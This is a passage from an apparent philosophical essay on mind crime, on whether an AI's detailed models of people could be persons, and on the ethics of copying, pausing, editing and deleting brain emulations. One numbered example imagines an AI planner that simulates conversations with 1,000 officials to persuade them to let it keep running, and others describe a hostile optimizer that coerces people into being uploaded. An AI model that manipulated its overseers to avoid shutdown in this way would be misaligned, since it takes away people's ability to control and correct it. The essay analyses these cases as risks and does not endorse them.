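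Bradley and Saad's phrase "non-negligible" avoids these results by excluding very small probabilities, but it doesn't specify a threshold. Any exact threshold will also look arbitrary, because a system just above it would receive protection and a nearly identical system just below it would not. This is less of a problem for a faithful emulation than for a bucket. Serious arguments and the most popular family of theories in the PhilPapers survey support the emulation's consciousness, so a probability of one in a trillion would be very hard to defend.

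Bradley and Saad recommend delaying such systems until people have resolved the ethical problems. They also point out that useful emulations are not about to arrive, so nobody yet has a reason to discount their interests. Now is therefore a good time to decide what probability of moral status is too high to ignore, before anyone owns an emulation and can profit from setting a higher threshold.

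## When a predictive model might itself be a person

An agent that never scans a brain could still create people. Suppose an optimizer uses only an engineer's emails, her work records and general knowledge of human behaviour to predict what she will do next week. It starts with a few statistical rules. To improve its forecasts, it models her beliefs and aims, then how she reasons from them, then how tiredness or fear changes her reasoning. If it keeps adding detail, the program may eventually contain someone who thinks and feels.

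Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Nonperson Predicates* compares modeling a person with the history of astronomy. Early astronomers fitted the movements of the planets with cycles. Later ones used gravity to calculate where a simplified Uranus would be from moment to moment, and their models were accurate enough that small differences between its calculated and observed positions revealed Neptune. He expects the most accurate model of a person to similarly resemble that person step by step. A good enough model of Yudkowsky would say that it seemed to have experiences, for much the same reason that he does.

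Arbital points out that a model of Yudkowsky could be a person without being Yudkowsky. A model of the engineer might have an invented childhood and only half her memories, and still be able to suffer. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that very many brains could fit the same record of someone's life. That is a good reason to think the model won't be her, but it doesn't show that the model won't be a person.

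### What Bostrom meant by mind crime

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that a very detailed simulation of a real or hypothetical human mind might be conscious. Events inside a superintelligence's computer could then matter morally even if they affected nothing outside it, contrary to what people normally assume. He calls this problem "mind crime". In his example, a machine experiments on trillions of simulated people and destroys them when it has nothing more to learn from them, as scientists do with laboratory rats. He compares the result to genocide, possibly with far more victims than any in history.

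He thinks that whether creating conscious simulations is wrong would depend on how they lived, and especially on how their lives felt to them.

Isolating the AI would not prevent this because, as LessWrong notes, it could commit mind crime without affecting anything outside its box. Stuart Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had already raised the problem in 2012 for an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Suppose a government asks an oracle whether banning cash would cause riots, and the oracle simulates a city to find out. It answers "no", and the government never learns that the simulation contained people. Restricting the oracle to one-word answers might stop it from manipulating its operators, but the oracle would need just as much modelling to choose the right word.

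Bostrom discusses mind crime alongside failures that end in human extinction. A reader in Grace's online discussion of the book objected that mind crime doesn't belong there, because it lets living people carry on and could happen more than once. The objection seems right as a matter of classification, but the harm to the simulated people is the same whether or not anyone outside the computer survives.

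### Four routes

Predicting humans is the most obvious way for an AI to create people by accident, and it could happen during ordinary tasks. Arbital gives the example of reading a toaster oven's instructions. To understand a badly written sentence, a reader has to work out what its author meant. A sufficiently powerful AI might do this by modelling the author in far more detail than the task needs.

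An AI might also model other civilizations, to learn about aliens or about whoever might be simulating it. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, add that it might rerun the evolution of life on Earth to estimate how often civilizations arise. If the simulated animals could feel, the experiment would repeat hundreds of millions of years of hunger, disease and predation before any people evolved. Separately, Yudkowsky would forbid all but the safest AIs from thinking about distant civilizations in detail, because a detailed model of a hostile superintelligence might itself be dangerous.

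The agent's models of itself might also be people. A paperclip machine improving its own code will compare many possible successors, and running them may be the surest way to do that. According to Arbital, some of those successors could be conscious even if the present machine isn't. The machine might start and erase trillions of them while choosing an upgrade. Its builders could therefore have avoided creating a person themselves and still have built a machine that creates people.

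Finally, parts of an AI might be persons even if they don't model anyone. In Arbital's hypothetical example, the most efficient program for allocating a computer's memory turns out to be a complete agent that can reflect on itself. According to Arbital, this would be a lesser disaster if such programs felt neither pleasure nor pain, because they would occasionally die but wouldn't suffer.

Sotala and Gloor are less reassuring about pain. Pain evolved because it guides behaviour, which suggests that it may be the simplest way to do so. A superintelligence might then build worker programs that can suffer, because such programs work better. They might also feel little pleasure. On one theory of emotion, fear and anger prompt specific responses, while joy encourages open-ended play that builds skills and friendships. A central controller might have plenty of use for specific responses but none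 for workers that act independently and form friendships.

This is a fairly weak argument about what an engineer would build. Evolution could only modify existing nervous systems, and a thermostat corrects its errors without any apparent pain. Sotala and Gloor acknowledge that much depends on how simple a program can be and still suffer. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, few components of an AI would have it.

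### How the numbers grow

An agent may need many models of the same person. Arbital describes an agent trying to work out whether a man called Fred is unhappy. It considers thousands or millions of hypotheses about him, and running the ones in which Fred suffers might create someone who suffers. Yudkowsky writes that such models "die when they are disproven", because the agent stops running a hypothesis when new evidence rules it out.

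A planner multiplies the hypotheses by the actions it is considering. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent wants to persuade 1,000 officials to let it keep running. It has 50 possible ways to approach each official. Because it doesn't know how tired or suspicious they will be, it tries each approach on 200 versions of the official, in simulated conversations that last ten minutes. The total is

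*1,000 × 50 × 200 = 10,000,000*

conversations, containing about 190 years of experience.

If the agent plans three conversations in a row instead of one, the number of options it has to consider for each version of an official rises from 50 to 125,000. A good planner would abandon most of these sequences early, but abandoning one means ending a simulation in which the official may have been a person.

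How bad this is depends on what counts as harm. If stopping a run is like killing someone, the agent's simpler plan amounts to killing ten million people. If only suffering matters, and one conversation in a hundred is frightening throughout, the plan causes about 1.9 years of fear in total. The runs may also be so alike that counting each as a separate person seems wrong, though when many people have the same kind of headache, we still count each person's pain separately.

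Using emulations, at $8,000 per hour of experience, the simpler plan would cost about $13 billion. Carlsmith's estimate of the computing needed to match a brain's performance implies about $30 an hour, which would reduce the total to $50 million. If a program that needs so little computing could be a person, the cost of computing would protect modelled people much less than emulated ones. Even so, running the same 10,000 conversations for everyone on Earth would cost about $410 trillion, so the agent would have good reason to model only those who could affect its plans.

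### Whether an efficient model would contain anyone

These numbers matter only if the models are people. A forecaster might work with probabilities and never simulate any person exactly, as in the earlier case of the engineer and the fault. A superintelligence that can understand people in detail might also be clever enough to avoid simulating them by brute force.

Yudkowsky replied in 2008 that this would be very convenient, but nobody knows it to be true. Marking part of a model as abstract doesn't remove it from the computation, and the parts may still affect one another in whatever way makes a mind conscious. Arbital similarly argues that a program probably doesn't need to represent individual neurons to be a person, so it might still be one if it models some parts of a mind very roughly and the rest in enough detail.

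The comparison with astronomy can support either side. Babylonian astronomers predicted lunar eclipses from an 18-year cycle in their records, without modelling how anything moved. Much of human behaviour is just as easy to forecast. In the survey tests described earlier, predicting that each person would give the most common answer was right more often than not, and nobody thinks a list of common answers is a person.

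Babylonian astronomers predicted the movements of planets from past records, a method that could never have found Neptune. Similarly, an optimizer is most likely to need a detailed model of a mind when it forecasts how someone would act in an unfamiliar situation or what they would conclude after long reflection, because it has no past cases to copy. It could therefore probably do most of its forecasting without creating anyone, but it is much less certain that it could do all of it. Anyone who claims that an AI's models are harmless should specify which questions the AI has to answer with them.

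### Characters in language models

Language models already produce characters who talk about their feelings. A user can ask a model to continue a story about a frightened prisoner, or to answer a survey as a particular living person. In both cases, the model has to predict what that person would say.

A reader of Yudkowsky's essay recalled the common advice that writers be cruel to their characters, and wondered whether an imagined victim might be a person too. He thought such characters were probably too sketchy to count as people, but that an AI could imagine them in much more detail. Unscrupulous editors might then have an AI write stories in which bad things happen to people.

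It is hard to say who would have moral status in a language model. It might be the network, which stays the same whichever character it produces. It might be the character, who could appear in thousands of conversations at once or share a single scene with several others. Or it might be one run of the program, from the user's first message to the last. The number of victims depends heavily on which of these it is. Whether anyone suffers could also depend on it, because a network might produce a terrified character without being terrified, as an actor can.

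A character's own claim to be conscious is weak evidence, for the same reason that a chatbot's is. In Yudkowsky's description, a good model of him would say that it had experiences for much the same reason that he does, which suggests better evidence to look for. Researchers could check whether the state that makes a character say "I'm frightened" also narrows its attention, changes its plans and persists after the conversation changes topic. If the state affected only the choice of words, the network would more likely be imitating how frightened people talk. Finding the wider effects would not settle the question for anyone who thinks that consciousness needs living tissue.

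The digital twins described earlier partly repeated published psychology and predicted choices about real money poorly, which suggests that current characters often don't reproduce the mechanisms behind human behaviour. These results are good reasons to doubt that a twin is a copy of its subject, but they don't rule out that the twin is a person, since it could be a person very unlike its subject.

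Very few philosophers in the 2020 PhilPapers survey thought that any AI systems of the time were conscious, but that was before chatbots were widely used. Bradley and Saad's standard, a non-negligible probability of having interests, could apply to characters as well as emulations. A faithful emulation has a stronger claim because it copies the organization of a brain that almost everyone agrees is conscious, whereas a character mainly copies what people have written.

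### A test that only clears programs

Yudkowsky's proposed safeguard is a nonperson predicate, a test that examines a program and returns either "definitely not a person" or "don't know". It may return "don't know" for any number of harmless programs, but it must never clear a program that is a person. An AI with such a test would run only the models that the test cleared.

A test that returned "don't know" for every program would never make a mistake, but it would be useless because the AI couldn't run even a calculator. Lookup tables and simple sums are easy to clear, but a useful test must also clear programs complex enough to predict people acceptably or to model future versions of the AI. Yudkowsky said he had no test that went beyond trivial cases, and an older version of LessWrong's entry describes him as pessimistic about finding one in time.

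In theory, the test's designers wouldn't have to solve the problem of consciousness completely. If they knew one property that every person must have, they could clear any program that lacked it as not a person. They could also combine several tests and clear a program that passed any of them. This would clear more programs, but each test would add mistakes. If ten tests each wrongly cleared one person in a thousand, together they might clear as many as one in a hundred.

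Some kinds of program are too flexible to clear as a group. A gravitational simulation of the planets is surely harmless, but Arbital warns that a large enough gravitational system could be arranged to work as a computer, and that computer could run a person. The test would therefore have to examine what each simulation was doing as well as the equations it used.

A worse problem is that the AI would be searching for accurate models, and a model that is a person may be among the most accurate. Suppose a test meant to exclude such models misses only one in a million, and the AI searches through a billion of them. About a thousand will pass. If those thousand predict people better than any harmless model does, the AI will choose one of them, even if nobody designed it to evade the test. An error rate measured on randomly chosen programs would therefore understate the risk that the model the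 AI chose is a person.

The test must also avoid creating a person. A reader on Arbital noted that if the test involves running a program and asking it whether it feels conscious, any harm may already have happened by the time it answers. Even a careful analysis of the program might include a computation that is itself a person.

Another reader doubted that personhood is all or nothing, since he cared less about a dog than a human and even less about a fly. A test with two answers could allow for this by clearing only programs below the lowest level of personhood anyone thinks matters. But the lower its designers set that level, the fewer useful models it would clear.

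### Asking the AI to define a person

A reader asked Yudkowsky why builders would have to solve this problem themselves instead of leaving it to the AI. He replied that the AI would need to understand consciousness without ever simulating anything conscious. Asking the AI what people would conclude after a thousand years of thought carries the risk described earlier, that it will model them thinking. Arbital describes this as a problem of order, because the builders need a solution before they can safely ask the AI for one.

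Christiano doubted that this circularity was unavoidable. He asked his opponents to consider the first AI that could flag every harmful computation and clear most of the useful ones. If that AI could learn to do so without harming anyone, its builders could use it to guide everything that came later. He also wanted the AI to have preferences about its own thinking, instead of choosing a method first and checking it afterwards. Its reason for running a program would be a clue to whether the program was harmful. If it wanted to predict what a person would do, that alone should make it cautious.

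Yudkowsky thought that a rough definition of a person would fail in the cases that matter, because an AI looking for the best model the definition allowed would tend to find models that were people the definition had missed.

Christiano's approach looks workable if the builders can tolerate many false alarms. An AI doesn't need a perfect definition of a person if it refuses every doubtful computation or asks a living person about it. An AI that mostly designed bridges would lose little by doing this. But if its work was predicting people, the doubtful computations would often be the useful ones, and its owners would be under constant pressure to let it run them.

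### What the precautions would cost

The paperclip machine would have no reason to adopt any of these safeguards, because it has no reason to avoid harming the people in its models. Its builders would have to add them before it took control. The safeguards make most sense for people who want to build an AI that cares about such harm, or one that stays under their command.

Builders could avoid the main risk by designing an AI that doesn't model minds, which LessWrong's older entry calls a "mindblind genie". Arbital's version allows a narrow class of models that its builders are confident aren't sentient. A self-driving car, for example, can often predict a pedestrian's path from her speed and direction without representing what she believes. A mindblind AI would also find it harder to manipulate its programmers. But it couldn't negotiate, teach, or work out what an unclear instruction meant,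 and an AI trained on human writing to imitate the people who wrote it wouldn't qualify as mindblind. The design suits an AI that improves engines or chips, but it would rule out most uses of chatbots. It also wouldn't stop the AI's own working parts from being persons.

Builders who need forecasts of people could limit how detailed the models are. They might restrict the memory available for each person, ban repeated simulation of the same individual, or stop every run after a few seconds. For opinion surveys, this might reduce accuracy only slightly, since Park and colleagues' model did almost as well with most of each interview deleted. A memory limit would be harder to apply to a language model, which has no separate file for each character and uses the same network for all of them. No one knows where to set the limit either, because the simplest possible person might be much simpler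 than a human.

Arbital also suggests accepting a small amount of harm while an AI helps to solve the problem. The builders would try to make sure any people it created were happy, and would store them instead of erasing them. This might be reasonable for a handful of people. The planner in the earlier example created ten million in one attempt at persuasion, so the builders would need a reliable way to count models before they could know the harm was small. A reader in Grace's discussion went further and argued that an AI would be a qualified success if it harmed simulated people only until it knew better, since the good it did later could be vastly greater. That argument would justify harming almost any number of people if the promised future was large enough.

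Laws could require companies to record how many people their systems model, in what detail and for how long, and to justify painful experiments before running them. Inspectors would need access to the computations themselves, because the outputs might look innocent. The law would also have to define whom it protects. *AI Ethics What Duties Do We Owe a Sentient Digital Mind*, from Ethics Unwrapped, reports a broad definition of mind crime that covers the abuse of "digitally mapped human brains or conscious artificial intelligence". A court could tell fairly easily whether a company had mapped someone's brain. But for a model built from emails and interviews, the court would have to decide whether the program was conscious, and the company would have an interest in denying it.

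A law could avoid the question of whether a model is a person by regulating something measurable, such as the computing used to model one individual. It would then burden some harmless programs and miss some small ones that were people. Keeping records would probably cost little compared with running the models, while a strict limit on how detailed the models can be could make a company's forecasts worse than a foreign competitor's. Countries would therefore agree more easily on records than on limits, although records alone wouldn't protect anyone.

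## What is owed to people who are stored, copied or deleted

A law for emulated people would need to do more than define whom it protects, because an owner can do things to an emulation that nobody can do to a living person. The owner can store an emulation for a century, run a thousand copies at once, erase an afternoon from its memory or change what it wants. Even if we assume that emulations are conscious and matter morally, each of these treatments raises its own questions, and so does the scan, which destroys the brain.

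### Whether a scanned person has died

A perfect copy of someone isn't automatically that person. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and therefore has the same kind of experiences. If someone kills Chalmers, he dies even though the twin lives on. Copying his brain's organization may be enough to produce consciousness, but it isn't enough by itself to keep him alive.

Philosophers disagree about what it takes for a person to survive. On bodily accounts, a person survives only as long as their brain or living body does. On psychological accounts, they survive if someone later has memories, beliefs and intentions that grew out of theirs in the right way. On closest-continuer accounts, they survive as whichever later being most closely continues them. Supporters of branching identity think one person can continue as several, who become separate people as soon as they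 diverge.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit doubted that identity was the right thing to ask about. He imagined a machine that destroys a person while scanning them and builds replicas in two other places. *Replication Ethics* (Kent, 2019) explains his reasoning. The original can't be identical to both replicas, and there is no reason to choose one over the other. But having two successors is very different from having none. Parfit concluded that the original is neither replica but should regard the result as about as good as ordinary survival, because what matters is psychological continuity.

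The table applies these accounts to someone whose brain the scan destroyed.

| Account | Scan never run | Run once | Run many times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily | Dead | Dead; the emulation is somebody new | Dead; each emulation is somebody new |
| Psychological | No further life | Survives | Has many successors but can't be identical to all of them |
| Closest continuer | No further life | Survives | Survives only if one successor is closer than the others |
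| Branching | No further life | Survives | Survives as each of them |
| Parfit | Nothing that matters continues | About as good as survival | About as good as survival |

While a scan exists, nobody can be sure that it will never run. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, compare becoming an emulation to waking from a coma. Suppose an optimizer scans a teacher in 2050 and somebody runs the scan in 2150. On Bostrom and Shulman's view, she has survived. If the optimizer instead deletes the scan in 2149, she never wakes up. The optimizer would have begun killing her in 2050, when she had her last experience, and finished 99 years later.

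Chalmers also gives an argument against survival, which starts with a scan that leaves the brain unharmed. Afterwards there are two conscious beings, BioDave in the old body and DigiDave in the computer. DigiDave presumably has some rights, but most people would say that BioDave is Dave and keeps his friends and possessions. If DigiDave isn't Dave while BioDave is alive, it's hard to see how destroying BioDave's brain could turn DigiDave into Dave. A closest-continuer theorist can accept that it does, but then Dave's survival depends on what happens to a body other than the one he survives in. A supporter of branching would say that DigiDave was a continuation of Dave all along. Chalmers is inclined to think he would survive a destructive scan, but says he would hesitate before undergoing one.

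Many people who distrust scanning would accept having their neurons replaced gradually by artificial ones. Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading over Scan-and-Copy*, think this is inconsistent. They imagine an intermediate procedure in which artificial neurons learn what the real ones do and then all take over at the same instant. This differs from gradual replacement only in speed. A scan could produce the same artificial brain in a different place. If neither speed nor place decides whether someone dies, scanning and gradual replacement must have the same result.

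This is a good argument for treating the two procedures alike, but it doesn't show that anyone survives either. Someone who is sure that scanning kills could conclude that gradual replacement kills slowly. Wiley and Koene also assume an artificial brain with a physical part for each neuron, so their argument applies less directly to a program running on 20,000 chips.

McKenzie and colleagues asked 22 biostasis practitioners whether the best possible emulation would be a genuine revival for themselves or someone they knew. Sixteen (73%) at least leaned towards yes, including 13 who mostly or fully expected that it would be. Five (23%) at least leaned towards no, including four who mostly or fully expected that it would not be. One was unsure.

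These are people who chose to work on preserving brains, and philosophers are more doubtful. McKenzie and colleagues cite a poll in which 40.1% of philosophers said a person would die in a teletransporter, which destroys the body and rebuilds it elsewhere, and 35.2% said the person would survive. When the PhilPapers survey asked about a digital emulation, 54% expected death. The difference suggests that, for some of them, running the mind on a computer raises more doubt about survival than copying it does.

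Asking the emulation wouldn't help, because a faithful one would repeat the opinion the original held before the scan. One practitioner pointed out that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would still be enthusiastic, while one of a sceptic would be upset to learn what it was running on.

Because opinion is so divided, it makes sense to be cautious both about scanning a person, since the scan might kill them, and about deleting the scan, since the person might still be saved.

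### Consent to the scan

The easiest case is a volunteer who is about to die. *The Ethics of Exponential Life Extension through Brain Preservation* (Cerullo, 2016) argues that people should see chemical preservation of the brain as a life-saving procedure. This is reasonable for a patient with a week to live, because she loses only a week if the procedure turns out to kill her, while a healthy 40-year-old could lose half a lifetime.

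A volunteer also has to know what she is agreeing to. Someone who consents to wake up once, as herself, hasn't consented to become a thousand workers or to be sold to aliens. McKenzie and colleagues mention the fear that someone with bad intentions might control the system running one's mind, and note that this should worry people more if they think the emulation would really be them. A volunteer who is confident of surviving as an emulation therefore has the most reason to ask who will own the computer.

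People disagree more about uploading someone who never agreed to a scan but would approve after thinking it over. Greenblatt doesn't count such an upload as a death, but admits that these cases are messy, especially if the AI uploaded the person because it knew they would approve. In a forum discussion, a critic objected that most people, by their current values, would consider such an upload closer to death than survival.

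In an emergency, a surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient without permission because most people would want the operation and the patient can't answer. This doesn't excuse a surgeon who fails to ask a patient who is awake. Nor would it excuse an optimizer that scanned people without asking them, unless there was no time to ask.

Approval after the scan is even weaker evidence. If scanning kills the person, only the emulation is left to give an opinion, and it owes its existence to the procedure. An optimizer predicting what people would approve of would also have a stake in the answer, and it could choose whichever method of "reflection" produced approval.

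The same critic imagined an AI that manoeuvres people into a choice between dying, living in modest conditions and being uploaded to a life a thousand times better. He expected most people to choose uploading, but called their consent ambiguous at best. Whether it counts depends largely on who created the danger. Offering to upload people would be a rescue if an asteroid were about to destroy the Earth, but it is closer to a robber's demand for money if the optimizer itself is about to boil the oceans. The person may be right to accept, and the optimizer should still respect the choice, but accepting doesn't excuse the threat. The optimizer could keep people alive in shelters using very little of its resources, so it wouldn't need to make them choose between uploading and death.

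Uploading someone by force is a serious wrong even if it isn't killing. On a bodily account of personal identity, the optimizer has killed the victim and made a copy, while on a psychological account it has destroyed her body and abducted her. Which account is right affects how many deaths to count and whether anyone is left to rescue. Bostrom and Shulman say that pirating a digital mind can amount to kidnapping and human trafficking.

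### Whether a thousand copies suffer a thousand times

Kent tests the value of copies with a thought experiment. Alice is 21 and dying, but her brain is intact, and researchers can scan it and emulate the rest of her life. They could run that life many times, or run one life each for the same number of different people. Alice's programs are sealed off from the world and have the same inputs, so every Alice lives exactly the same life and none knows about the others.

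If each life has the same value, a billion copies of Alice are worth as much as a billion different people. Kent finds this hard to accept. He discusses whether each repetition might add less value than a new person's life would, or none at all. One argument that repetition adds nothing is that nobody can say exactly how many times a computer is running a program. Someone could imagine every wire split lengthwise and count one computer as two.

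Bostrom and Shulman say that two runs of the same program produce twice as much experience as one. Oddly, this implies that if an operator ran every calculation on two sets of chips to catch errors, an emulation in pain would suffer twice as much.

Kent's example is about good lives, and some of his reasons for preferring variety don't apply to pain. Giving Alice a billion lives and everyone else none seems unfair, and a billion identical lives may seem less interesting than a billion different ones. But a torture victim doesn't suffer less because someone else has already felt exactly the same pain. Anyone who denies that a thousand copies in pain are a thousand harms would have to claim that the copies all share a single experience.

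That claim might be true, but it would take near certainty to rely on it. Suppose an operator thinks there is only a 10% chance that identical copies count separately. The expected harm of running a thousand of them in pain is

*0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 1 = 100.9*

times the harm of running one.

Exact copies would also be rare. An optimizer looking for information would learn nothing by running the same program twice with the same inputs, and a second identical worker would only repeat the same work. An agent making threats might still run exact copies to multiply the harm. Most other copies would differ slightly. Kent argues that if exact repetition added nothing, a copy that saw one shade of colour differently for a moment could add almost nothing. But then we would have to decide how different two lives must be before both count fully, and nobody has a way to measure that. Counting every run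 is simpler and avoids the risk of ignoring real victims.

Running an emulation faster doesn't make its pain less harmful. At five times human speed, ten minutes of pain takes two minutes on a clock, but the emulation still experiences ten minutes.

### Deleting one copy, or the last

In his talk *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, Aaronson considers ten copies of an AI program. He says that deleting five of them seems "at most like assault, or some sort of misdemeanor offense" (quoted in the newsletter Exolymph, 2016). Murder, by contrast, destroys something that nobody can recover. He labelled the talk as entertainment, but the idea matches his 2013 essay's rule against destroying what is irreplaceable.

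The claim that deleting a copy harms no one is convincing for ten identical files that nobody is running, because deleting five of them removes no experience and no memory. Once the copies are running, each forms memories that the others lack. Some supporters of emulation think that every such branch immediately becomes a distinct person, and that ending it is therefore death. McKenzie and colleagues contrast this with the view that a person consists mainly of memories, which might allow someone to delete a branch as long as its memories were kept.

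If an owner deletes a copy that has worked for an hour since it split from its template, that hour is lost, but everything before it still exists in the template. A patient who forgets an hour because of a sedative loses the same amount, and nobody thinks the patient has died. A copy that has run for ten years may have a new profession, new friends and different values, and a backup from ten years ago wouldn't replace it. The loss grows with everything that exists only in the deleted copy, though there is no exact moment at which deletion changes from forgetting into killing.

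The choice between these views matters greatly in an economy that uses short-lived workers. If copies of one person did 100 million one-hour jobs and each was deleted afterwards, the result would be 100 million deaths on the strictest branching view, but 100 million forgotten hours on the memory view.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Shulman and Bostrom expect owners to be under pressure to keep replacing old minds with newer ones that earn more on the same hardware. As a result, a huge number of adult minds could die when only days old, though they could have lived for centuries. If it is bad to die young when one could have lived a long time, these minds would have a strong claim to longer lives or some other compensation. Shulman and Bostrom concede that it is unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person.

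Deleting the last copy of a person is much worse than deleting one of several, on almost any view. On a psychological account, deletion ends the person's last chance of living again. On a bodily account, the person died when the scan destroyed their brain, but deletion still destroys an irreplaceable record of them. The main exception is a copy whose only likely future is abuse. Someone who expected their scan to be tortured for centuries might reasonably want it deleted.

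### Pausing, resetting and editing

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes a principle of analogy for judging how emulated animals are treated. According to the bioethics site BioEdge, he thinks researchers should assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. An experiment that would be cruel to a mouse would then also be cruel to an emulated mouse. The same approach works fairly well for people, though some treatments have no close equivalent in ordinary life.

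Pausing an emulation is like giving her a perfect anaesthetic. She feels nothing, doesn't age and wakes without noticing a gap. An hour's pause might do her very little harm, but after a century's pause everyone she loved could be dead. Pausing her without permission is therefore more like imprisonment than torture, and it becomes worse the longer it lasts.

Running an emulated person slowly can cut her off in the same way. Gizmodo, reporting on a talk by Sandberg, asks whether an emulated person has a right to run in real time so she can interact with the rest of society. At 1/120 of human speed, the speed of the largest brain-scale test so far, she would need two hours to take part in one minute of conversation.

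Resetting an emulation to an earlier saved state erases its memory of everything that happened since, but doesn't undo any pain it felt. A patient who was awake during surgery still suffered, even if they later forgot it. Resetting also removes the only witness, because an emulation that can't remember the previous session can't learn to distrust the operator or complain to anyone else.

An operator could obtain an emulated person's consent by resetting her after each refusal and asking again. Suppose an emulated chemist has a 1% chance of agreeing to a dangerous job each time the operator asks, depending on her mood and the wording of the question. After 300 attempts, there is about a 95% chance that she will have agreed at least once. The operator could then save the copy that agreed and delete the record of the other attempts. A signed agreement from an emulation is therefore weak evidence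 of consent unless someone can check how many times the operator asked.

Editing is more direct, because the operator changes her until she wants the job. Bostrom and Shulman say that if a mind can give informed consent, no one should make it work without that consent. But they don't think consent is always enough, because an owner can engineer it. They also warn about people who are unusually compliant to begin with. An employer could search eight billion people for someone who agrees to almost anything, then copy that person a million times. The copies might form an exploited underclass even though every one of them had consented. Bostrom and Shulman would prefer that nobody make minds likely to lead wretched lives, even if those minds would be glad to exist.

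They don't object in general to designing new minds with particular motives. Editing an existing person is harder to justify, because the edit overrides wishes she already had. If the edit is large enough, a psychological account of identity might imply that she hasn't survived it. Restoring the unedited version, explaining the proposed change and asking her is a better test than asking the edited version. This protects her only if the operator abandons the edit when she refuses.

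### What people can do in advance

Existing law gives these people very little protection. McKenzie and colleagues know of no jurisdiction that lets biostasis begin before a doctor has declared the patient legally dead, so a preserved person starts out with the legal status of a corpse. No regulator has approved a biostasis procedure as a medical treatment. McKenzie and colleagues asked 22 practitioners when a regulator might approve one based on indirect signs of good preservation. Eight didn't know, and the most common guess among the others was between 2060 and 2100. Nobody has yet emulated a human, so no court has had to decide whether an emulated human is a person or property.

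People can leave instructions with their preserved brains. These might allow one running copy but not several, forbid editing, or require a trusted relative to be present when the person wakes. At least one company offers to cremate clients' remains to keep them from a hostile AI or malicious people, and lets clients decide which events would make the risk too great. But preserved people can't update their instructions, and may have banned something they would later have wanted.

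Written instructions wouldn't restrain the paperclip machine. Cremation would work, because no agent can scan ashes, but it would have to happen before the machine took control, and it would destroy any chance of a good revival. Suppose, with invented figures, that a client sees a 10% chance of a good revival and a 1% chance of abuse. Cremation is the better choice only if she thinks the abuse would be more than ten times as bad as the revival would be good. Cremating clients wouldn't protect living people, since the machine could scan them directly.

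For scans that already exist, controlling who can run them may be more useful. An archive could encrypt each scan and divide the key among five trustees, so that any three could unlock it together. A thief who copied the encrypted file could not run it without the key. The protection would fail if the optimizing agent captured three trustees, or scanned them and questioned their emulations. Preserved brains are more exposed because nobody can encrypt tissue.

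Security also affects how much researchers should publish. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that openness would make emulation technology safer if people can secure the computers that run it. If computers are unavoidably insecure, openness might make things worse, because anyone who stole a scan would also have the software to run it.

A secure computer doesn't protect an emulation from the computer's owner. Bostrom and Shulman therefore think society will have to monitor any hardware able to hold such minds, including private machines, much as child protection services can enter a home. To protect the owner's legitimate secrets, a digital inspector could search the whole system, report only whether it had found a crime, and then forget the rest. The inspector would be a mind too, so before it starts, it should agree to lose those memories. Inspections could deter companies and individuals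 as long as governments were stronger, but they would be useless against an agent that had already defeated every government.

The last measure is to keep saved states so that someone can make amends later. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the makers of early AI systems restricted for safety reasons could preserve those systems and compensate them once it was safe. Owners could do the same for emulated people. At the price assumed earlier, storing one person's record would cost $60,000, about as much as running her for an hour and a half, so an owner who can afford to run her can also afford to save her before deleting her.

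Saved states can repair some harms better than others. Restoring a deleted person gives her back her future, and restoring an edited person returns her own aims. But if an emulation is tortured and then restored from a state saved before the torture, the person who wakes up doesn't remember it and may not be the one who suffered. A state saved after the torture preserves the victim along with her trauma. It would be better to save both states and, if possible, ask the victim what she wants.

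The paperclip machine would keep such states only if it expected to benefit from them. If it kept them, a kinder agent could later buy or capture the archive, wake the people in it and try to compensate them, but the archive could just as easily pass to an agent that would treat them worse.
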